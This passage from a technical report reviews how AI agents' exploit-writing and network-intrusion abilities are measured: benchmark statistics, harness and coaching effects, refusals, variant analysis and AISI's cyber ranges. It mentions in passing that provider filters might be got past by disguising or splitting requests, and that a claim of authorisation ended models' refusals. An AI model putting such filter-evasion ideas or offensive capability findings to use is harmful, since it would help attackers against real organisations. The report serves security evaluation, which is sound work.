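where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 of 41, this gives about 30% to 59%. So the result is compatible with Mythos Preview being able to exploit fewer than a third of such flaws, or more than half.

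The formula also gives sensible intervals for scores of 0% and 100%. In the main setting, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on none of the 41 flaws, which gives an interval of 0% to 9%. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 41, which gives 91% to 100%. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to the choice of flaws. However, a perfect score on 41 flaws doesn't rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

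This interval treats the 41 flaws as a random sample of similar ones, which they aren't, and it doesn't cover the variation between runs. If Lee and Brumley had made three new runs on each flaw, they might have counted 16 or 20 successes. Extra runs would reduce the error from this variation, but not the error from using only these 41 flaws. Treating the 123 runs as independent cases would make the interval too narrow, because three runs on one flaw give little information about other flaws.

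Small samples are an even bigger problem for claims about a single vulnerability. Even with 50 runs per vulnerability, which Anthropic has used in its own testing, an observed success rate of 30% would have an interval of 19% to 44%.

ExploitGym has far more tasks, so its intervals are narrower, at about 15% to 20% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 16% for GPT-5.5. The intervals overlap slightly, but both models attempted the same tasks, so the tasks that only one of them solved are a better test of whether Mythos Preview's lead is luck. Of those tasks, Mythos Preview solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. If the models were equally good and the tasks independent, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times. The lead is probably real, though Mythos Preview's extra instruction file may account for part of it.

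### Where the range of 25% to 85% comes from

He et al. argue that single runs are unreliable, citing a study in which agents repeated the same attack 100 times each. They give success rates of 25% to 85% "across five" agents, but the original study, Erdem's *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), covers four models.

The target was a server with three deliberately weak services: a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with an easy password, and a file server that anyone could enter. A run counted as a full success if the agent got into all three.

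| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Stopping early |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Reaching the limit of 25 steps, or stopping early |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | Declaring the job finished too soon |

The range of 25% to 85% runs from the worst model to the best, and does not describe variation between repeated tests of one model. With 100 runs each, the intervals are about 18% to 34% for the Qwen model and 77% to 91% for Gemini, so the experiment measured both rates fairly well. Erdem and colleagues are still right to distrust single runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56% of its runs, so a single run would have been nearly as likely to fail as to succeed, and could not have shown that rate.

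Even the ranking is doubtful, because errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers cut short 39 of Claude's runs. The other 61 all succeeded, so Claude might well have come first without the overload. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0, while the others ran at 0.3. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choices. Erdem had meant to use 0.3 for all four and discovered the mistake afterwards.

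The models are old or small and the target is easy, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current agents write exploits for memory errors. The study is more useful for showing what repeated runs can uncover, because with one run per model, nobody would have noticed that Claude's failures had a common cause outside the model.

### Time, money and turns

Wang and colleagues stopped ExploitGym's main runs after two hours. To check whether this was long enough, they gave two models six hours per task and counted the successes over time. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 15 successes after half an hour and gained almost none afterwards. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, and its total had not clearly levelled off by six hours.

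A two-hour score is therefore close to Opus 4.6's limit but understates what Mythos Preview could do for an attacker with more time. The evidence covers only two models, both from the first half of 2026, so a tester can't assume that a newer model's curve will have either shape.

The longer runs also raised the number of different tasks that at least one model had solved, from 190 to 239. Models may have solved some of the 49 extra tasks because they had more time, and others just because they tried again.

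The table shows what the runs of up to two hours used, averaged over all 898 tasks. Wang and colleagues did not publish costs for Mythos Preview. The last column is each model's total cost divided by its number of successes.

| Model | Minutes per task | Model calls per task | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 375 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 104 | 444 | $25.43 | $423 |
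| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 54 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 175 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 286 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 246 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most per task but the least per success. Its successful runs cost $23 on average, but that figure leaves out the failed runs and understates the cost of an exploit by a factor of 11. A low spending limit per task would have hurt GPT-5.5's results the most, despite its low cost per success.

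Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns. They define a turn as one round of the model thinking plus one tool call, and allow 300 per run. They argue that a spending limit penalises models whose makers charge more, and that a time limit penalises models whose servers are slow that day. In ExploitBench, models that reached the same tier differed by at most a factor of about two in turns, but by more than a factor of ten in time.

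They also cite ExploitGym, where the number of model calls varied eightfold under the same two-hour limit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lowest figure, 54 calls, is for Opus 4.7, which usually stopped on its own after about 14 minutes. Among the other five models in the table, the number of calls varied only about 2.5-fold, and some of that may also come from early stopping.

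Turns aren't equal units of work either. Lee and Brumley found that some models wrote about three times as much per turn as others, and their prompt encourages models to make several tool calls at once. Turns are a good basis for comparing models under the same harness, but attackers and defenders spend money and time, so a report should give the number of turns, the cost and the time taken.

Whatever the unit, the limit may be too low for some models. Lee and Brumley doubt that this explains the weaker models' failures in ExploitBench, because many of those runs ended before reaching the limit. But Mythos Preview needed 206 turns on average (standard deviation 67) when it got beyond the sandbox, so the limit of 300 probably cut off some runs that would have succeeded. Epoch AI says the public leaderboard's results all come from the same turn limit, so they can't show how much any model would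 gain from a higher one. The best evidence would be a curve of successes against turns, up to a limit several times higher.

### Coaching and other harness effects

For a second set of ExploitBench runs, Lee and Brumley added automatic coaching. The harness sent the agent a message when it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and when it tried to stop early. The messages contained no technical help with the flaw.

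| Flaws out of 41 on which the model... | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| reached the patched code | 41 → 41 | 40 → 29 | 41 → 41 |
| built a primitive inside the sandbox | 13 → 22 | 16 → 8 | 35 → 37 |
| got beyond the sandbox | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 21 → 27 |
| ran its own code | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 16 |

At the third tier, inside the sandbox, Gemini led without coaching and GPT-5.5 led with it, so the harness decided which model looked better.

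The coaching itself may not have harmed Gemini. Lee and Brumley report that about three times as many of its coached runs ended early because the connection to the model failed. Gemini also did worse at reaching the patched code, the easiest step. Both facts suggest technical failures caused at least part of the drop. Mythos Preview's change from 18 to 16 is small enough to be chance.

GPT-5.5 had its one full success in Codex CLI, where it built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, nearly as many as with coaching. Using Codex CLI instead of the plain harness made little difference to how many flaws GPT-5.5 could fully exploit, but it cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. An attacker would presumably use the cheaper tool, so costs measured in a plain research harness may be several times too high.

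Harnesses can also change results in ways that are easy to overlook. Erdem's harness kept the whole conversation for Qwen, but only the opening messages and the latest ten for the three cloud models. Qwen tried a password from the file server on the remote login in 57% of runs, while Claude and Gemini never did. They may have failed to connect the password with the remote login, or the harness may already have deleted the message containing it. GPT-4o-mini also had a shortened history but reused passwords in 49% of runs, so deletion can't be the whole explanation.

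### Refusals, filters and broken connections

A model can also fail because it refuses the task or because its provider's filters block it. The trusted-access programmes behind ExploitGym's main results switch off the providers' filters but don't remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the 898 tasks, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. These refusals count as failures, though the effect is small. If GPT-5.4 had solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, it would have had about two more successes.

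OpenAI's default filters made a much bigger difference. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 again with the filters on, the agent was stopped before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it got through an average of 4.4 requests and was still gathering information when it was blocked. None of the attempts made progress towards an exploit.

The same model solved 120 tasks with the filters off and made no progress with them on. The result with filters off is an estimate of what an approved user could do, or an attacker who had obtained the model without its filters. The result with filters on shows what an ordinary customer would get by asking openly for an exploit. It doesn't show what a determined attacker could get from the public product, because Wang and colleagues used their standard prompt and didn't try to get past the filters, for instance by disguising the request or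 splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

The wording of the request may also matter. Erdem told the models that the security assessment was authorised, and if a model refused at the start, the harness repeated this. No model kept refusing after that in any of the 400 runs. But Erdem didn't try any other wording, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have attacked such a simple target without the claim of authorisation.

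Testers also have to distinguish refusals from technical failures, or they may credit a model with safety behaviour it didn't show. An early draft of Erdem's paper reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. Erdem then went through the full logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from overloaded servers. The harness had been recording almost any failed request to Anthropic as a refusal.

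### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the following to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- the exact version of the model and of the harness, the reasoning effort, the temperature if the tester can set it, and the full prompt, including any instructions that only some models received;
- what the agent knew about the flaw, which build it attacked, which mitigations were on and how the checker decided success;
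- the number of runs on each flaw and the number that succeeded, so that readers can work out all three success rates;
- a confidence interval for the headline figure, with a statement of whether it covers the choice of flaws, the variation between runs or both;
- the limits on time, money and turns, how many runs reached them, and how successes accumulated up to that point;
- the total cost, including failed runs;
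- any coaching or human help during a run, and any shortening of the conversation history;
- which safeguards were on, whether the tester had special access, and how many runs ended in a refusal by the model or a block by the provider;
- how many runs ended because of technical failures, and whether the tester repeated them, left them out or counted them as failures;
- any other runs that the tester left out, and whether the rule for excluding them was set before anyone saw the results.

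## Measuring variant analysis

A test of variant analysis starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and measures how well an agent finds related ones. ExploitGym's judge would reject a run for using a different flaw, but that run could be the best possible result in this kind of test.

### From one flaw to the next

In variant analysis, the analyst takes a known flaw and its fix, works out the underlying mistake, searches for that mistake elsewhere, and confirms each candidate. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, describe a case in which their AI system, AFuzz, did all four steps in V8.

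The known flaw was in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Maglev stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535, so an operation with more inputs than that got a wrong count. AFuzz found the same mistake in Turboshaft, a different compiler with its own code, and wrote a WebAssembly program that triggered it. That program looks nothing like the JavaScript program that triggers the Maglev flaw. Google has since fixed the Turboshaft flaw (CVE-2026-2649).

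The search depends heavily on how the analyst describes the mistake. A description that named Maglev's own functions would never have led to Turboshaft, while "a number that doesn't fit" would match a lot of harmless code. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the analyst copies a search rule too directly from a patch, the rule may match the safety check that the patch added, and so find code that is already safe.

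Confirming a bug also requires care. When AFuzz runs a test program, it gets an automatic warning if the program relies on a setting that turns security off, or if V8 merely detected a problem and shut itself down, which usually isn't a bug.

The results fall into three main groups:

| Kind of variant | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling flaw | The same mistake in separately written code | The Maglev and Turboshaft flaws |
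| Incomplete fix | The original flaw, still exploitable in some way after the fix | CVE-2020-14343 in PyYAML, left by the fix for CVE-2020-1747 |
| Copied code | The original faulty code in another place that never received the fix | An old copy of a library inside another program |

A sibling can be in a different product. Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* (2022) describes how a PHP flaw, in which the program converted a 64-bit length to a 32-bit number, prompted a search that led to a flaw in the SQLite database engine. Incomplete fixes can be as serious as new flaws. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) reports that an incomplete fix in PyYAML later allowed attackers to run code, and gives further examples from Pillow and Django.

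A test should report the three kinds separately because they differ in difficulty. Early code-comparison programs such as ReDeBug and VUDDY could already find unpatched copies on a large scale, so an agent that finds only copies is not doing anything new.

A tester can look for an incomplete fix by asking the agent to attack the patched version. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an agent called PAGENT produced almost three times as many inputs that crashed patched programs as any other agent in the comparison. Such a crash may mean that the fix is incomplete, or that PAGENT hit another flaw that the patch was not meant to cover, so someone has to trace the cause before counting the crash as a way around the fix.

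*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "variant" in a different sense from the one used here, to mean another input that triggers the same flaw. The researchers keep an input only if the official fix blocks it. These inputs are useful for testing a proposed patch, since a patch that blocks only the original input is incomplete.

### How often attackers use variants

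Stone (2022), a member of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days used in attacks and disclosed by mid-June 2022 were variants of earlier flaws. For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 of 41 (41%), up from 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

Many of these variants existed because the original fix was incomplete. In iOS, for example, developers had made the program reject sizes that were too large, but not sizes that were too small. The count also includes flaws that returned when developers accidentally undid a fix. In a separate post, Stone (2022) describes a Safari flaw that was fixed in 2013, reintroduced in 2016 and found in an attack in 2022.

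The rise from 25% to 41% could have causes other than worse fixes. Google suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants or detecting attacks that use them, or that attackers may have started using variants more often. Chance could also explain some of the rise, since the 95% interval for 17 of 41 is 28% to 57%.

These counts are a good reason to look for variants, but they don't show how many variants a typical flaw has, because they include only those that attackers were caught using. They are also getting old. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 but doesn't give the share that were variants.

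### Scoring without knowing the total

A tester can't work out what share of the variants an agent found, because nobody knows how many exist. An agent that reports five real variants may have found all of them or only a tenth. Exploit benchmarks don't have this problem because they have a fixed number of tasks. Precision, the share of the agent's reports that are correct, is easier to measure, but someone has to check every report or a random sample.

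There doesn't appear to be an accepted benchmark for variant analysis, or for finding ways around a fix. Researchers have done much more to test whether AI can write fixes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets used for that purpose. For variants, a tester has to choose between four imperfect designs:

| Design | What it can measure | Main bias |
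|---|---|---|
| Planted variants | The share of planted flaws that the agent finds | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
| Historical replay | The share of later-fixed variants that the agent finds | Variants that nobody recorded are missing from the answer list |
| Open search with human confirmation | The number of real flaws found, and precision | Flaws that the agent missed stay invisible |
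| Comparison with rule-based tools | Whether the agent finds more for the same budget | The result depends on who wrote the rules and which tools people have already run on the target |

### Planted variants

A tester can measure variant analysis by writing several versions of a known mistake into a program. The tester knows how many flaws were planted, so the share found is easy to calculate, but the planted flaws may not resemble real ones. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) criticises the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial test cases, because its file names include the type of flaw, so a model could give the right answer without reading the code. The paper also cites research in which detection accuracy was 10.5% higher on average on artificial datasets such as Juliet than on real code. Korda and Evron use these problems to justify testing their own tool by open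 search instead, so they have some interest in the argument, but the file names are easy to check.

Planting variants can take less work if a language model writes them, but they still need checking. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026), some model-written program variants didn't compile and others didn't meet the conditions in the prompt. As with VAST's imitation targets, the tester has to check that each planted flaw is the intended mistake. The program may also contain real variants that nobody planted, and an automatic checker would count an agent's report of one as an error.

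### Historical replay

In a historical replay, the agent gets the code as it stood when developers fixed the first flaw. The tester then scores the agent on whether it finds the variants that developers fixed later. The flaws and the code are real, and the later fixes provide the answer list.

In an invented example, developers fix a flaw in January 2025 and eight variants of it over the next 18 months. An agent searches the January code and submits 12 reports, each about a different suspected flaw. Five match variants that the developers fixed, and the automatic checker counts the other seven as errors. Reviewers then examine those seven and find three real variants that nobody had reported.

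| Measure | Automatic score | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Precision | 42% | 67% |
| Share of the eight known variants found | 63% | 63% |

The automatic scoring counted three newly discovered flaws as mistakes. This error could even reverse a ranking, because it lowers the score of an agent that finds new flaws but not of one that finds only well-known variants.

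The 63% is the share of known variants that the agent found, five of the eight. If those eight were typical, 63% would also be a fair estimate of its share of all variants, and its eight real findings would imply about 13 variants in total. But the variants that people found within 18 months were probably among the easier ones, so the agent's true share is probably lower. Adding its three discoveries to the list would raise the score to 8 of 11, or 73%, but would bias it upward because the agent had found all three.

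The answer list is rarely complete, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. According to Charrier and colleagues, SonicWall patched a flaw in a remote-access product in March 2024 without assigning a CVE. The list may also contain flaws that the agent couldn't have found. A replay starting from the 2013 Safari fix shouldn't penalise an agent for missing a flaw that developers reintroduced three years later. Contamination is also a risk, since models can memorise security patches, as *PatchBench* (2026) warns.

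Wu and colleagues ran a test that comes close to a historical replay. They used version 5.8.4 of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, and collected the CVEs from the notes for the next three releases. They could locate 64 of the 68 CVEs in the old code. A system got credit for a flaw if it named the file and function that the developers later changed. One of the systems was their own BugStone-E2E, which searches for flaws using 1,033 rules derived from past fixes.

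| System | Model | Flaws found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 (52%) |
| OpenAI's Codex security scan | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's reference harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |

This is not quite a test of variant analysis, because the systems didn't start from one flaw and the 64 flaws needn't be related. Still, a small model with rules from past vulnerabilities found more flaws than stronger models without them, which suggests that past flaws are a useful guide. The evidence is limited because the systems differed in many other ways, and each ran with its own default settings. The rules also come from CVEs published between 2022 and 2026, so the 52% is fair only if Wu and colleagues kept wolfSSL's later fixes out of the rules.

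The length of the answer list made a large difference to the scores. Wu and colleagues first used a list of nine flaws from a disclosure programme run with Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's harness and Visa's both found none of those nine, but they found 15 and three flaws respectively on the longer list. A replay of a single flaw may have even fewer than nine later variants, so a tester should combine many replays before ranking agents.

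Matching by file and function agreed with human judgements in 59 of 63 cases, but it can pass a report that names the right function for the wrong reason. BugStone-E2E reported 103 findings with one model and 70 with another, far more than the listed flaws it found. Wu and colleagues note that unmatched findings may be real flaws that no advisory covers yet, so the replay can't measure the system's precision. It also can't show what a longer list would contain. The systems together missed 21 of the 64 listed flaws.

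### Open search with human confirmation

In an open search, the agent looks for variants in current code and people check what it reports. Google has worked on this since mid-2023, when it began Project Naptime, a vulnerability research framework focused particularly on automating variant analysis. In its announcement, reproduced in mbgsec (2025), the team recommends many independent runs because models explored several ideas inefficiently within one run. Naptime later became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind.

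Google Project Zero (2024) concentrated on variants because attackers kept using ones that fuzzing had failed to catch, and because a known flaw gives the model a concrete place to start. In the team's first large real-world experiment, the agent received recent changes to SQLite's code, along with the developers' description of each, and looked for related problems that remained. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory error in which SQLite used the special value −1 as if it were a position in a list. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

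This was a real and probably exploitable flaw, but whether it was a variant is debatable. The agent started from recent code changes, not necessarily security fixes, and the team describes the flaw as only loosely related to the change that led to it. Human analysts also often find one bug while studying another. A tester should decide in advance whether any new flaw counts or only one with the same underlying mistake. It would also help to run the agent on the same code without telling it about the known flaw, and compare the results to see whether knowing about that flaw helps.

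The SQLite result doesn't provide a success rate either, because Google didn't publish how many changes the agent examined or how many leads were false. Reports of single discoveries generally have this problem. For example, Google announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw before attackers could exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

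Park and Yun provide better figures from running AFuzz on V8 for about a month, using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Their budget covered about 750 of the 3,146 past security bugs they had collected. AFuzz found 40 bugs, starting from 34 of those 750. V8's developers had fixed 28 of the 40 and confirmed two more. Three were duplicates, and seven were still awaiting a verdict.

The success rate again depends on which bugs are counted. Excluding duplicates, AFuzz found about five bugs per 100 starting points. But several were departures from the JavaScript standard with no obvious use to an attacker, and six required an experimental setting to be enabled. Google's bounty programme paid rewards for only four, about one for every 190 starting points. Others may also have been security flaws, so the rate for vulnerabilities is probably between these two figures.

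The figures for each starting point also depend on the order of the search. AFuzz skips an idea if it has already tried nearly the same one in the same place. If two old bugs would both have led to the same new flaw, only the one AFuzz used first is credited with finding it.

Newer models may well do better than Opus 4.6. AFuzz also used the past bugs to find another 18 bugs, not counting one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari.

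### Comparison with rule-based tools

Rule-based tools such as CodeQL search code for patterns that a person has described. Evaluators can compare an agent with one of these tools on the same code without knowing how many variants the code contains, because they only need to see which finds more. For a fair comparison, both need the same budget, including the time people spend writing rules and checking reports.

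When an agent is compared with a pattern-matching tool, the result can depend on what the person writing the tool's rules has seen. Park and Yun argue that such tools would miss the Turboshaft flaw because its code differs so much from Maglev's. That is plausible for a rule based on Maglev alone, but someone who had seen both flaws could write a rule that caught both. The rule writer should therefore see only what the agent sees.

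The published comparisons for Big Sleep and AFuzz are with fuzzers, and the budgets were not equal. Park and Yun ran AFuzz for about a month but ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, for 72 hours, and Fuzzilli found nothing. Google Project Zero ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding the SQLite flaw. But AFL is poorly suited to database queries, and the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

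V8 and SQLite also put fuzzers at a disadvantage. People have fuzzed both for years and fixed what they found, so most of the remaining flaws are ones that fuzzers miss. An agent would probably have a smaller lead over fuzzers on software that nobody had fuzzed. Rule-based tools are at the same disadvantage if the developers already use them.

BugStone-E2E combines agents with rules. Simple rules first pick out suspicious places in the code, and lightweight filters discard some of them before a model examines the rest. Across 15 programs, the filters cut the number of candidates from about 745,000 to 293,000.

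Human checking can still be the largest expense. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study that used 135 rules to flag 22,568 possible flaws in the Linux kernel. Reviewers examined 400 and confirmed 246 (62%). If those 400 were typical, about 13,900 of the flags would be real. Checking the whole list at ten minutes each would take nearly 3,800 hours. A comparison that equalised only computing costs would leave out this work and favour the tool with the longest list.

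## Testing on simulated networks and live systems

Most exploit tests give the agent access to the vulnerable program from the start. An attacker has to find that program on a network first, and usually has more to do after the exploit works. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, keeping a foothold, gaining higher privileges, obtaining credentials, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective. A test on a single flaw normally covers only one of these stages, such as initial access or gaining higher privileges.

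### What a real target adds

A company may have thousands of machines, and an outsider doesn't know which of them run the vulnerable product. After finding one, the attacker has to learn which version it runs, because the exploit may not work on every version. Some programs display a version number, but it can be unreliable because suppliers sometimes add a security fix to an old release without changing the number. The flaw may also be behind a firewall, or an agent may be unable to reach it without knowing how the application works, as in the VAST experiments.

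A live network also records what the attacker does. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* describes an intrusion in which, according to Microsoft, attackers used an AI tool to change accounts, tools and routes quickly whenever something failed. The speed helped them, but the repeated attempts left a large trail for defenders to find. An agent in ExploitGym or ExploitBench can fail many times without this risk of detection, while on a real network one failed attempt may lead the owner to patch the flaw.

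Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's exploit works 60% of the time in the laboratory. Against a company that has the flaw, the agent has a 70% chance of finding the right machine, a 50% chance of being able to reach the flaw and a 50% chance of finishing before anyone stops it. It would get into 10.5% of such companies. An attacker who tried 20 of them would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. The risk to any one company can therefore be low even when an attacker who doesn't care which company they enter is likely to succeed.

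### Networks with a planted route

*PACEbench* (2025) adds some of these difficulties one at a time. Its simplest tasks have a single vulnerable machine. Some tasks mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, so the agent has to find the right target. Others require the agent to use one compromised machine to reach the next. The last group puts the vulnerable application behind a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks.

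The seven models tested had trouble with the more complex networks, and none got past a firewall. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, so these results are weak evidence about current agents. The firewall result was also ambiguous at the time, because a score of zero could mean either that the models lacked the skill or that the task had no solution. A firewall is only one kind of defence, and while it can block a request, it doesn't investigate what the sender does next.

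The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds larger cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines for attack exercises. Until recently, each range had a planted chain of vulnerabilities leading from the first access to the goal. The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
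|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

The figures for the newer version and GPT-5.5 come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version succeeded six times on The Last Ones, up from three, but ten runs are too few to be sure that it was better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes real improvement more likely.

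Cooling Tower also shows that a long chain tests later skills only in agents that complete the earlier steps. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. To measure each skill separately, a tester could start some runs with the earlier steps already done.

The budget matters here too. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

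A planted route guarantees that the range has a solution and lets the tester count the steps an agent completes. It also makes the range easier than a network whose owner has tried to remove every route. As of July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range to date, Zero Energy, has some of these defences and no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

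The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it with its own administrators. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Each machine also has endpoint protection, software designed to detect and block malicious activity.

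The agent started on its own Linux machine, with access to the network but no login for it. AISI told the agent to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator and gave it no further guidance. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can sometimes use it in place of the password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, and the press coverage adds the number of runs, the times and the costs.

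| Model | Complete solutions | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. Leaving the run out seems fair, since the fault was unrelated to the agent. Counting it as a failure would give a success rate of 11 out of 12, or 92%.

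The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, that was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Mathur also calls the network "weakly defended", but AISI used that description for The Last Ones.

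GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate. That interval covers only repeated attempts on this network, and the rate would probably vary much more between different companies' networks.

AISI hadn't planted a route in the range, so it didn't know in advance whether the range had a solution. If every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, but the two Astra models succeeded, which showed that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on a solvable task. AISI also didn't need a judge to check that the agent had used the intended flaw, because any route to the password hash counted.

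The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The forecast shows that the designers did not think the range was easy, but it doesn't prove that it was hard, especially since the set-up contained a mistake that helped the agents.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

The mistake was in the range's router. Help Net Security quotes AISI's explanation that the agents could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and domain controllers, which manage a domain's accounts, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login.

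AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". Companies often commission tests of this kind to learn what an intruder could do after an employee opens a malicious attachment or loses a password. But the agents skipped part of the attack that AISI had meant to test, so the 12 out of 12 result is poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could have entered the network from outside.

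The other limits that AISI gives are as follows.

| Condition in the test | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Nobody monitored the network, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents | The agents could work for 15 or 40 hours without anyone cutting them off, although the automatic endpoint protection was running |
| Virtualization-based security was off, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets that Windows keeps in memory | Stealing credentials was probably easier |
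| The systems had only the patches available before September 2026 | Flaws that suppliers fixed later were still present |
| The goal was a single password hash | The agents did not have to steal data, stay in the network or cause damage |
| The network was small, with no cloud identity provider, no real users and no old systems left over from earlier years | The agents had less to search and no cloud defences to face, but also fewer neglected machines and nobody to deceive |
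| The models' safeguards were off | An ordinary customer of OpenAI would not get the same results |

AISI turned off virtualization-based security because it worked badly with the range's own virtual machines, not to help the agents. A tester could avoid the problem by using physical machines, but they would cost more.

The lack of a response team is probably the most important of these limits. Endpoint protection may stop a suspicious program, but an analyst can also investigate how it got there, disconnect the machine and change the passwords. If an agent takes 42.6 hours, the analyst has nearly two days to do this. If AISI published the time of the first alert in each run, readers could at least estimate how often a competent team would have had a chance to intervene.

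The safeguards would matter less if attackers could get an equally capable model without them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to become about as capable as Astra during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open models lag four to six months behind the best closed ones. A provider can't monitor or block what people do with a model they run on their own machines.

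### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these limits, AISI believes the two models can probably do more than the test revealed, mainly because of how the agents solved the range. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

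AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results. Since GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every run, such help could only make it faster or cheaper on this range, or let it succeed on a harder one. AISI also ran the tests without internet access, a restriction an attacker wouldn't face.

The results are a reasonable "floor" for what the models can do under these conditions, but not for their success rate against real companies, because the router mistake, the missing defenders and the disabled protections all probably made the test easier. If a security team had stopped half of the runs, the success rate would have been 50%, however much unused ability the models had.

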